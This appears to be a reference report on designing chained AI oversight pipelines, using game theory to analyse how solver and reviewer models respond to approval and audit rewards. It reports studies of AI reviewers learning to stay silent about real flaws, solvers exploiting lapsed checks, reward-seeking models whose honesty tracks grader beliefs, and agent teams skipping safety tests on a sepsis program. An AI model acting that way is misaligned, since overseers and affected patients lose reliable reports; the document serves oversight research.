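# Designing chained oversight pipelines whose stages need no beliefs about one another

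## What is a chained oversight pipeline, and what does a stage need to believe?

In a chained oversight pipeline, several reviewers, often AI systems themselves, examine an AI system's work one after another before anyone acts on it. Such pipelines belong to scalable oversight, the study of how weaker overseers can supervise stronger AI systems. These methods are needed because competent human attention is scarce. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent may act faster than a person can review its work, or may operate outside the reviewer's expertise. A long proof or a large change to a program can be both too much to review in time and too specialized for the reviewer.

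The case for a chain is that judging a criticism can be easier than judging the work. Someone who could not find the error in a forty-line proof can often tell whether a complaint about line 14 is right, because they know where to look. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 human annotators and sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some annotators answered a question, some compared two answers and wrote a critique, and some compared two critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.29% for plain answers to 82.50% for critiques and 90.62% for critiques of critiques. Some of that rise comes from extra labour, since every critique builds on earlier answers. But a majority vote over plain answers, at the same total effort as a critique of critiques, reached only 81.81%, about nine points lower than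 the chain.

The results are less consistent when an AI writes the answers. On harder mathematics questions, people scored 43.75% alone, 68.75% when they judged answers from the model Qwen2.5-72B, 70.31% when they judged its critiques, and 65.62% when they judged critiques of those critiques (a drop small enough to be chance). AI reviewers were noticeably weak at higher-order critique, though current models are far stronger than those tested.

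Two methods related to the chain, iterated amplification and debate, also split up the overseer's job. Iterated amplification splits a hard question into easier parts and trains a model on the answer assembled from them. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats both methods as branches of the same research programme. That programme remains mostly research, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

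Each added level is also another place where oversight can fail. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a nested scheme in which trusted models oversee stronger ones, which then become the trusted overseers of the next round. Every round has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. For a capability gap of 400 Elo points (the rating scale used in chess), the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in a debate game and 10.0% in a game of finding backdoors in code. A pipeline that reviews a single piece of work can recover from a missed problem because a later stage can catch it, but this happens only if each stage has reason to do its part.

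### A solver, two reviewers and an audit

This report uses one example throughout. A coding model, the solver, submits a patch to a payments program. Reviewer 1, another model, reads the patch and reports whether it is sound. Reviewer 2 reads the patch and reviewer 1's report and adds a second report, and the operator accepts or rejects the patch on that basis. A human engineer also audits one patch in ten, chosen at random. An audit here means a trusted and expensive check of whether the work is sound. The solver and the two reviewers are the stages of the pipeline, meaning that each receives work, acts once and gets a reward.

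Such a pipeline is a game in the technical sense, because each participant's result depends on both its own choices and the others'. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts games with one-person decisions, where the uncertain part of the outcome is a "move of nature". A farmer choosing when to sow faces this kind of uncertainty, since she has to estimate the weather. In poker, a player has to predict opponents who are also trying to predict her.

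A game consists of the players, the actions open to each, and the payoffs, which are the numbers each player receives for every combination of actions. A strategy specifies what a stage will do for everything it might observe. Private information is what one stage knows and the others do not. For example, reviewer 1 might have noticed that the patch crashes on an empty input when nobody else has seen it yet.

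Whether reviewer 1 should report the flaw depends on the operator's reward scheme. Under an *approval reward*, reviewer 1 gains 2 points if reviewer 2 upholds its objection, loses 1 if reviewer 2 dismisses it, and gets nothing for staying silent.

| Approval reward: payoff to reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 would uphold the objection | Reviewer 2 would dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | 2 | −1 |
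| Stay silent | 0 | 0 |

Reporting is best in the left column and silence in the right. If p is the probability that reviewer 2 upholds the objection, the expected payoff from reporting is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, which is higher than the payoff from silence only when p is above one third. The estimate of p is a first-order belief, meaning a belief about another stage's type or behaviour.

A stage may also need higher-order beliefs, which are beliefs about beliefs. Suppose reviewer 2 lacks the time to check every objection, so it upholds those from reviewers it considers careful. Reviewer 1 then has to estimate what reviewer 2 thinks of reviewer 1. This regress has no natural end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* explains that what a player expects of its opponents depends on what it thinks they expect of it, and their expectations depend in turn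 on what they think it expects.

An operator whose design depends on beliefs of this kind is assuming that AI systems hold them, which nobody can yet confirm. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build a general theory in which an AI agent's private type includes its preferences, its capabilities and its whole hierarchy of beliefs about the other agents. They add that present agents may lack sophisticated higher-order beliefs, while future ones may reason more deeply than people do.

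The usual way to predict play in a game is to look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is best given the others. In the simplest case, reviewer 2 earns a point for upholding a sound objection and nothing otherwise. In one equilibrium, reviewer 1 reports the flaw and reviewer 2 upholds the objection. In another, reviewer 1 stays silent because reviewer 2 would dismiss any objection, and reviewer 2 loses no points by this because no objection ever arrives. Reviewer 1 cannot tell from the payoffs alone which equilibrium it is in. A later section considers whether reasoning backwards from the last stage can rule out the silent one.

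Under an *audit reward*, reviewer 1 instead gains 10 points if the engineer audits the patch and confirms its report, loses 10 if the engineer audits the patch and contradicts its report, and gets nothing without an audit. Silence counts as a report that the patch is sound. If the engineer audits one patch in ten, a correct report earns 1 point on average and a wrong one loses 1.

| Audit reward: average payoff to reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 would uphold the objection | Reviewer 2 would dismiss it |
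|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw | 1 | 1 |
| Stay silent | −1 | −1 |

The columns are identical, so reviewer 1 can ignore reviewer 2. Reporting the flaw is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the other agents do. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) defines dominance the same way for learned policies. A policy is dominant for an agent if its expected return is at least that of any other policy, whatever policies the other agents follow. Later sections also use a stricter notion, obvious dominance, which requires a strategy's worst outcome to be at least as good as the best outcome of any deviation.

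A dominant strategy removes only the need for beliefs about the *other stages*, so reviewer 1 still needs a view about the patch. If it thinks the flaw is real with probability q, reporting earns 2q − 1 on average and silence earns 1 − 2q, so it should report whenever q is above one half. The example also assumes that the engineer's audits are accurate and that reviewer 2 cannot influence which patches she audits.

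### What an incentive is for a trained model

A trained reviewer need not want points or work out how to get them. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" operationally, meaning that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour when the training signal locally raises its probability. During training, the stage acts many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. No step requires the model to reason about its reward, or even to represent that it has one. Reviewer 1 could therefore learn to report flaws under the audit reward without having any concept of an audit.

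However, some models do act on beliefs about what their grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred a certain coding style and an opposing authority, such as the user or the developer, preferred its opposite. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. They measured how closely each copy's code followed the grader's supposed preference. Across checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the tendency to follow the grader's preference generally increased during training. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

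If reviewer 2's approval determines reviewer 1's reward, reviewer 2 is in effect reviewer 1's grader, and a reward-seeking reviewer 1 will act on its beliefs about reviewer 2. So the operational definition does not remove the problem of beliefs, though it does mean that a simple incentive can shape a stage that has no such beliefs.

### Why a dominant incentive matters during training

Removing the need for strategic reasoning matters even for a stage that does none, because operators may train several stages at once. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the resulting non-stationarity, in which an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays fixed, because the other agents are still learning.

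Under the approval reward, reviewer 1's incentive to report a real flaw depends on how often reviewer 2 upholds sound objections. Suppose reviewer 2 upholds half of them early in training. Reporting then scores 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 points more than silence, so training pushes reviewer 1 to report. If reviewer 2 later drifts to upholding one in five, the advantage becomes 3 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.4 points, and the same training procedure teaches reviewer 1 to keep quiet about real flaws. Under the audit reward, the advantage of reporting stays at 2 points throughout.

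Agarwal and colleagues found the same kind of instability in a model of a solver and an AI reviewer (which they call an auditor) that can check the solver's answer in exchange for a deduction from its own reward. The solver gains from good behaviour only if the probability of a check, times the gap between reward and punishment, exceeds what it gets from misbehaving. But the reviewer gains from checking only if the solver misbehaves often enough, so when the solver behaves well the reviewer stops checking, and the solver then gains from misbehaving again. Under their assumptions, the game has no equilibrium in fixed actions, and learning does not in general converge to its one equilibrium in probabilities. Their remedy, a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards during training, cut hallucinations on programming tasks by up to 52% with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. A dominant incentive,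 if one can be built, would make this continual adjustment unnecessary.

A theorem in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) supports this intuition. It applies to learners that keep a running total of what each action would have earned and shift probability towards the actions with higher totals. Such a learner eventually stops playing any strictly dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse than some particular alternative whatever the other players do. This holds even if the other players learn by a different rule or don't learn at all.

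In the standard exponential version, each action's probability is proportional to e raised to its total. If reporting has a constant advantage of 2 points and both actions start out equally likely, the odds of silence against reporting after time t are e^(−2t), or about 1 in 400 at t = 3. If the engineer audits one patch in a hundred instead of one in ten, the advantage shrinks to 0.2 and reaching the same odds takes ten times as long. With no audits, the two actions tie. Reporting then dominates silence only in the weak sense, so the odds stay the same and the theorem doesn't guarantee that silence dies out. Noise is less of a threat. *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations* (2014) extends the extinction result to learners that observe their payoffs with random error, which is encouraging for a reward that arrives only when an audit covers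 the patch.

Some learners do not reliably learn to play a dominant action. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) analyses simple Q-learners, programs that estimate the value of each action and usually take the one with the highest estimate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is dominant although both players do better if both cooperate, these learners often cooperated. Each updated only the estimate for the action it had just taken, so the value of cooperating, learned while the other also cooperated, became outdated and stayed too high. Learners that update all their estimates at the same speed avoid this problem. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that, in a related class of games, Q-learners do reach the equilibrium in the long run given enough exploration, but the time this takes grows faster than exponentially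 as the learner puts more weight on future rewards.

The trap works because a Q-learner's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the other player's action, even though its best action does not. Under the audit reward in the table, by contrast, nothing reviewer 2 does changes reviewer 1's reward. This independence is a stronger property than dominance and probably safer for training. How far these results apply to large language models is less certain, because the theorems cover small games with a finite list of actions, whereas a reviewer can write almost anything.

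The rest of this reference examines whether every stage of a pipeline, including the solver and the last reviewer, can have an incentive that holds whatever the other stages do. Such an incentive has two drawbacks. The audit reward works only because an engineer keeps auditing patches, which takes the scarce time the pipeline was supposed to save. Information can also be lost before the decision, because reviewer 1 earns points for a correct verdict but none for telling reviewer 2 about the empty input. The operator may then see "flawed" from one reviewer and "sound" from the other, and not know which to trust.

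## Why do the stages of an ordinary pipeline have to guess about one another?

In an ordinary pipeline, a reviewer gains reward for catching errors and loses some for looking. Under such rewards, neither the solver nor the reviewer has a dominant strategy. Agarwal and colleagues model the pair with the game from the previous section, which is small enough to solve by hand.

### The solver and the reviewer

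The solver's answer is either sound or unsound. The reviewer decides whether to order a check, which in the basic version of the game always reveals whether the answer is sound. The solver receives r_A if the answer passes a check or goes unchecked, and r_M if it fails one. The solver also gains Ω from an unsound answer, whether or not it is caught, because ordinary training can favour a plausible wrong answer over admitting uncertainty. The reviewer gains r_catch for exposing an unsound answer and loses r_fp for checking a sound one. It also loses r_audit for every check, and receives nothing if it doesn't order one.

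Let p_audit be the probability that the reviewer orders a check, and p_align the probability that the answer is sound. Each stage's incentive then comes down to a margin, the difference in expected reward between its two actions:

- Solver's margin for a sound answer: p_audit(r_A − r_M) − Ω
- Reviewer's margin for checking: r_catch − r_audit − p_align(r_catch + r_fp)

Suppose r_A = 1, r_M = −1, Ω = 0.5, r_catch = 1, r_fp = 0.5 and r_audit = 0.1. The solver's margin is 2 × p_audit − 0.5, so the solver does better by giving sound answers only if the reviewer checks more than 25% of answers. The reviewer's margin is 0.9 − 1.5 × p_align, so the reviewer does better by checking only if fewer than 60% of answers are sound. Each stage's best action depends on a rate that the other stage controls.

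| Payoffs (solver, reviewer) | Reviewer checks | Reviewer does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1, −0.6 | 1, 0 |
| Unsound answer | −0.5, 0.9 | 1.5, 0 |

In every cell of this table, one of the two would do better by switching actions. If the solver gives sound answers and the reviewer checks them, the reviewer saves 0.6 points by stopping. The solver then gains 0.5 points by giving unsound answers. The reviewer can now earn 0.9 by checking again, and the solver, facing −0.5, returns to sound answers. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, meaning one where each player always takes the same action.

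In the only equilibrium, which is mixed, 60% of the solver's answers are sound and the reviewer checks 25% of all answers. At those rates each stage is indifferent between its actions, so neither has a reason of its own to stay at the rate that keeps the other indifferent. The result is also bad for an operator. Three quarters of the 40% of answers that are unsound go unchecked, so 30% of all answers are wrong and get through.

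Harsher penalties for the solver do not help in equilibrium. If r_M falls from −1 to −4, the reviewer needs to check only 10% of answers to keep the solver indifferent, while the share of sound answers stays at 60%. Unchecked unsound answers rise to 36% of the total. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is known in the literature on inspection games as the paradox of penalties. They add that people in laboratory experiments did inspect less when punishments were higher, although offenders responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. In equilibrium, only the reviewer's rewards affect how often the solver's answers are sound, and the effect is weak. To get 95% sound answers with the other numbers unchanged, the operator would have to give the reviewer 11.5 points for each catch.

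Training need not settle at this equilibrium either. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies the running-total learners from the previous section in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the equilibrium mixes all the actions, the players almost always keep returning arbitrarily close to where they started. The result also holds if the players' payoffs are rescaled.

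The cycling result for zero-sum games also applies to the solver and the reviewer, although their game is not zero-sum, because these learners respond only to the difference in payoff between their own actions. With the numbers above, that difference is 2(p_audit − 0.25) for the solver and −1.5(p_align − 0.6) for the reviewer, the same as in a zero-sum game with the solver's stakes multiplied by 2 and the reviewer's by 1.5. Averaged over a long run, p_audit and p_align approach 25% and 60%, but an operator deploys one checkpoint, which may come from a phase in which the reviewer has almost stopped auditing. The theorem treats learning as smooth motion in continuous time, so it cannot show how fast or how regularly two language models would cycle.

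### Two coding models in training

Agarwal and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one as solver and one as reviewer. The solver either wrote a Python program for a benchmark problem or abstained. The reviewer read the problem and the program, then either wrote one test meant to fail if the program had a bug, or abstained. The benchmark's tests served as ground truth. Each run had 80 rounds, and in each round the solver trained for 75 steps, then the reviewer for 75. They evaluated the models on 200 held-out problems, with eight samples each.

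The outcomes were scored on a scale separate from the training rewards. A correct program that the reviewer left alone scored 1, a caught bug 0.5, an abstention by the solver 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and a missed bug −1.

In one run, the training rewards came from a fixed default table. By round 46 the reviewer was abstaining 99.7% of the time, and the run's score was negative throughout. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the reviewer's margin from looking for bugs, which disappeared as the solver improved and correct programs became common.

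The default reward table was probably part of the reason the reviewer abstained. A reviewer that abstained lost nothing on a buggy program and earned 0.05 points on a correct one. It lost 0.15 points for a test that missed the bug, 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test. A reviewer that was poor at writing tests could therefore learn to abstain even when there were plenty of bugs to find. At the end of the run, the solver was still submitting wrong programs in 59.8% of held-out samples.

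In the adaptive run, a controller chose among eight reward tables before each round, favouring those that had recently led to higher scores. The hallucination rate, here the share of samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program, fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. This is 52% lower than the 59.8% in the best of the other runs, which used default rewards, and is the reduction mentioned earlier. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, the rate was 56.75%, which is 32% lower than the 84.00% in a run with fixed right-or-wrong rewards.

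Some of this gain came from answering less. The adaptively trained solver abstained much more often than the others, and on LiveCodeBench it solved fewer problems overall than the solver trained on right-or-wrong rewards. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer, 99% of the LiveCodeBench answers it would have withheld were wrong, compared with 85% of its answers across all the problems. Its abstentions were therefore well chosen, but the problems were so hard for the model that most abstentions would have been justified anyway. Each variant was trained only once, so luck may explain some of the differences.

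A larger obstacle for oversight is that the controller needed to know how many programs were really correct to score each round. Benchmark tests provide this count automatically. In the payments pipeline, the operator would have to use the engineer's time to get it, and each stage's incentive would still depend on the other's behaviour between adjustments. A later section describes having the engineer instead check a random sample of the answers the reviewer did not flag, which makes it risky for the reviewer to stay silent whatever the solver does.

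### Leaving the check to someone else

When a pipeline has several reviewers, each has to guess how carefully the others will read. Suppose reviewers 1 and 2 each gain 1 point if either of them finds a flaw in the patch. Half of all patches have a flaw, and a thorough reading always finds it but lowers the reader's reward by 0.3 points. If reviewer 2 reads thoroughly with probability c, reading thoroughly changes reviewer 1's expected reward by 0.5(1 − c) − 0.3, which is positive only when c is below 40%. A reviewer that trusts its colleague to read thoroughly therefore has no reason to do so itself. Agarwal and colleagues list such free-riding among the problems of using several critics.

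Teams of AI agents leave checks undone even when nobody has set a reward that encourages it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, reported that groups of individually aligned agents can act in misaligned ways. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In their main experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions required the program to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the data provided, so the agents had to choose between them.

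Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent that did the whole job with a team in which a manager split the job into eight modules and gave each to a separate coder. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model. They ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6. With two less capable models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6, it was about 5 points and 1 point.

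The proposed explanation is diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of individuals to act less when others could act instead. Another Claude model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to 3.9 points after a regression controlled for the three behaviours, which on that estimate explain 84% of the gap. This is a statistical association, and runs in which an agent attempted a repair may also have differed in other ways.

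Review did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not work either. The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. This assigns the job to the safety lead, which then does not have to guess whether one of the seven other coders is already running the test.

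These agents probably weren't calculating the way reviewer 1 does in the example. Srinivasan and colleagues note that developers train models to follow specifications closely, and users often want them to stay within an assigned module. The evidence comes only from Claude models and is weaker outside the sepsis task. When the agents built a news recommender, the gaps ranged from 3 to 17 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

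### When only the decisive vote counts

Giving the reviewers the operator's goal of a correct final decision does not solve this problem, because honest reporting may still not be their best strategy. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) studies voters who all want the better of two options but have different information about which it is. The paper shows that sincere voting, in which each voter chooses the option that looks better on their own information, need not be an equilibrium.

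Each stage has to guess about the others because its vote affects the decision only when their votes leave the outcome open. Suppose three reviewers read a patch separately and the operator accepts it only if all three approve. Half of all patches are sound, and each reviewer's impression is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. Every reviewer gets 1 point if the final decision is right. Reviewer 1 appears to find a flaw, so on its own evidence the patch is 80% likely to be flawed.

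The operator rejects the patch if either of the other reviewers objects, so reviewer 1's vote matters only if both approve. If they vote honestly, their approval means that both had a good impression of the patch. Two favourable impressions and one unfavourable one give odds of (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2) to (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 4 to 1, that the patch is sound. Reviewer 1 should therefore approve a patch that it believes to be flawed.

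This advice holds only if the others are honest. If they approve everything, reviewer 1's vote is always decisive and its own impression is the only evidence available, so it should object. Each reviewer's best vote therefore depends on how the others vote.

In the equilibrium where all three reviewers follow the same rule, a reviewer who sees a flaw still approves the patch about 29% of the time. Flawed patches then get through 7.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% if everyone votes honestly. The reviewers accept this because they also wrongly reject fewer sound patches, and both mistakes reduce their reward equally. For a payments program, the operator would surely prefer honest votes. As more reviewers are added, the share of flawed patches that get through rises towards 16%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer proved the general result in 1998 for juries that must be unanimous to convict, showing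 that the chance of convicting an innocent defendant does not approach zero as the jury grows.

Majority voting fixes this example. A reviewer's vote is then decisive only when the other two disagree, so their impressions cancel out and reviewer 1 can follow its own. But the impressions cancel only if each reviewer recognizes flawed patches as reliably as sound ones. Suppose instead that each notices only half of all flawed patches and wrongly objects to 5% of sound ones. An objection is then much stronger evidence than an approval, so a one-to-one split suggests a flaw. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong would put the chance of a flaw at 34% on its own evidence, but at 73% if its vote is decisive. It should therefore object to a patch in which it sees no problem.

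Later work softened the conclusion, but the stages still have to guess. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) showed that where sincere voting would produce good group decisions, some equilibrium does so too. In the three-reviewer example with unanimous approval, one such equilibrium has reviewer 1 approve everything while the other two vote honestly. The decision is then right 80% of the time, up from 75.2% when all three are honest. But reviewer 2 or 3 could equally well be the one that approves everything, and if each of the three believes it has that role, the pipeline accepts every patch and is right half the time.

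*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) gives conditions under which sincere voting is an equilibrium once jurors can talk to each other or a trial can end without a verdict. A chain allows some communication, because later reviewers read earlier reports. That can cause information cascades (discussed in a later section), in which reviewers follow earlier reports and ignore their own evidence. Even when sincerity is an equilibrium, whether it is a reviewer's best choice still depends on what the others do.

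Training can lead a reviewer to vote this way even if it never reasons about decisive votes. In the unanimity example with honest colleagues, reviewer 1's vote changes the outcome in 16% of the cases in which it sees a flaw. In the other 84%, objecting and approving receive the same reward, so training on those cases favours neither vote. Within the 16%, approving is right four times out of five, so training on the shared reward pushes reviewer 1 towards approval. The audit reward would push it towards objecting, because that reward scores reviewer 1's own report in every audited case, whether or not the vote is decisive.

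## How much simpler than equilibrium can an incentive be?

Under the audit reward, reviewer 1 does not need to guess anything about reviewer 2, whereas playing an equilibrium can require knowing what reviewer 2 expects. The table lists several standards that economists have defined, from most to least demanding for an agent.

| Standard | What a stage must believe about the others | What else it must work out |
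|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | Their rewards, their rationality and their expectations | A best reply to the play it expects |
| Strategic simplicity | Their preferences, and that they are rational | A best reply to agents with those preferences |
| Dominance | Nothing | How its actions compare in every case |
| Obvious dominance | Nothing | The worst and best outcomes of each plan for its own moves |
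| Strong obvious dominance | Nothing | The worst and best outcomes of its present action |

A stage with a dominant strategy already needs no beliefs about the other stages. The last two standards reduce the reasoning it needs to see that the strategy is dominant.

### Equilibrium and what it presupposes

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) showed what knowledge among players is enough to guarantee an equilibrium. In the simplest case, each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do. Each player's choice is then a best reply to the others' actual choices, so together the choices form an equilibrium.

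Players usually have only conjectures, which are probability estimates of what the others will do. With two players, the conjectures form an equilibrium if each player knows both sets of payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture. For example, the solver and reviewer from the previous section have only one equilibrium, in which the reviewer thinks an answer is 60% likely to be sound and the solver thinks a check is 25% likely. If the solver instead thought a check was 40% likely, sound answers would earn it 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 points more than unsound ones. A reviewer that knew the solver's conjecture, and knew that the solver was rational, could then no longer think an answer was only 60% likely to be sound.

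With three or more players, the conditions become much stronger. The solver and reviewer 2 might disagree about what reviewer 1 will do, so the players also need a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have received different information. Their conjectures must also be common knowledge, which means everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Aumann and Brandenburger show by example that none of these conditions can be left out.

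The payments pipeline has three stages, so it falls under the stronger conditions. Models from different developers, trained on different data, have no obvious common prior. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, and players can reach an equilibrium by accident. Training might therefore bring three models to one without any of this knowledge, although the cycling described earlier shows that it might not.

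### When first-order beliefs are enough

*Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (Börgers and Li, 2018) proposes a standard between equilibrium and dominance. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns agents' actions into an outcome. In a strategically simple mechanism, an agent can choose well if it has a belief about the others' preferences and is certain that they are rational, and it gains nothing from working out what the others believe.

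In the formal definition, an agent has preferences u and a belief μ about the other agents' preferences. A belief about their *strategies* is compatible with μ if it could follow from μ when none of them plays a weakly dominated strategy. A strategy is weakly dominated if some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. A mechanism is strategically simple if, for every agent and every u and μ under consideration, a single strategy is a best reply to every compatible belief.

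A sale between two people illustrates the difference. Suppose a seller whose cost is $5 makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and believes the buyer's value is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 10. A rational buyer accepts any price up to their value, so the seller only has to maximize the profit per sale times the chance of a sale. The best price is $8, which earns $3 with probability 0.3. In a double auction, both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The seller's best price then depends on what the seller expects the buyer to name, which depends on what the buyer expects the seller to name, and so on.

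A pipeline can have the same structure as the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose reviewer 2 receives the audit reward and judges each objection from its own reading of the patch. Reviewer 1 receives the approval reward from the first section, so reporting a flaw increases its expected reward if reviewer 2 has more than a one-in-three chance of upholding the objection. Reviewer 1 needs to estimate how likely reviewer 2 is to recognize a crash on an empty input, but it does not need to know what reviewer 2 thinks of reviewer 1.

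However, a simple choice is not necessarily honest. If reviewer 1 believes that chance is below one third, it still does best to stay silent about a real flaw.

Every mechanism with dominant strategies is strategically simple, but so are some others. Börgers and Li show that, if the range of possible preferences and beliefs is rich enough, strategically simple mechanisms are "local dictatorships". In a local dictatorship, once every agent has discarded its dominated strategies, only one agent's remaining choice affects the outcome, though which agent this is can vary with everyone's preferences. In one example, a chairperson picks two options and a committee chooses between them by majority vote. Committee members vote for the option they prefer, while the chairperson has to think about the members' preferences. An operator who adopted this standard could therefore have one stage that needs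 beliefs about the others, provided the others had dominant strategies.

### A bidder who values an object at $10

Even a dominant strategy can be hard to recognize. The standard example is the sealed-bid second-price auction. Everyone bids at the same time, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. The table shows what a bidder who values the object at $10 gains from bidding $10 or $12.

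| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding $10 | Gain from bidding $12 |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4 | $4 |
| $11 | $0 | −$1 |
| $15 | $0 | $0 |

In every row, bidding $10 does at least as well as bidding $12. The extra $2 matters only when the highest rival bid is between the two, and the bidder then pays more than the object is worth to them. But a bidder who looks only at the range of possible results can miss this, because the best result of bidding $12, a gain of nearly $10, is better than the worst result of bidding $10, which is no gain. To see that $12 is a mistake, the bidder has to compare the bids one case at a time, which economists call contingent reasoning.

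In an ascending clock auction, the price rises and bidders choose whether to stay or quit for good. The last one left wins at the current price. Choosing when to quit amounts to choosing a bid in the sealed auction, but the comparison is much easier. If the price is $6, quitting earns $0, while staying and planning to quit at $10 earns at least $0. If the price is $11, quitting earns $0 and staying can never earn more. The bidder can see what to do without considering the rivals case by case.

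Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned this difference into a definition. (This is Shengwu Li, whereas Börgers's co-author is Jiangtao Li.) The definition rests on the *earliest points of departure* of two strategies. An information set is a point at which an agent must act, together with all the histories of play that it cannot tell apart there. An information set I is an earliest point of departure for strategies S and S′ if the two prescribe different actions at I and each of them could lead the agent to I. A strategy S is obviously dominant for agent i if, for every deviation S′ and every earliest point of departure I,

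sup uᵢ(h, S′, S₋ᵢ, d) ≤ inf uᵢ(h, S, S₋ᵢ, d).

Here uᵢ is the agent's payoff, h is the actual history, S₋ᵢ is the other agents' strategies, and d is the results of any chance events. The left side is the highest possible payoff from the deviation, and the right side is the lowest possible payoff from S, each taken over every h in I, every S₋ᵢ and every d. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof (OSP) if every agent has an obviously dominant strategy, whatever its preferences.

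The two auctions differ because of when the point of departure occurs. The plans "quit at $10" and "quit at $7" are identical until the price reaches $7. By then, nobody can win for $2, so that outcome doesn't count when comparing the plans. In the sealed auction, bids of $10 and $12 diverge as soon as they are made, when either could still win for $2.

The definition of obvious dominance treats chance the same way as other agents, so whether the audit reward makes reporting obviously dominant depends on how certain the reviewer is. If reviewer 1 is certain that the flaw is real, reporting it earns 10 points with an audit and 0 without one, while silence earns −10 or 0. The worst result of reporting equals the best result of silence, so reporting is obviously dominant. But if reviewer 1 is only 80% sure, reporting could lose 10 points and silence could earn 10, so reporting is no longer obviously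 dominant.

It succeeds again if reviewer 1 compares average points, because reporting earns 0.6 and silence earns −0.6 whatever the other stages do. Li allows an outcome to be a lottery that the planner runs publicly at the end, which covers the draw for whether the engineer audits the patch. Averaging over whether the flaw is real also requires assuming that the reviewer's 80% confidence is part of its preferences and not a chance event.

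### What an agent can recognize and check for itself

Li's first theorem concerns an agent that knows which decisions it might face and what outcomes might follow each of its plans, but not how those outcomes depend on the other agents' moves. Many different games are consistent with what it knows. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in all of them.

The sealed auction fails this test because a bidder could confuse it with a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid. In both, a bidder either wins at a price no higher than its own bid or pays nothing, so the coarse picture is the same. But suppose a bidder in the third-price auction values the object at $10 and its rivals bid $11 and $3. A bid of $10 would lose, while a bid of $12 would win at a price of $3, for a gain of $7. A bidder who cannot tell the two auctions apart therefore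 cannot be sure that $10 is the right bid.

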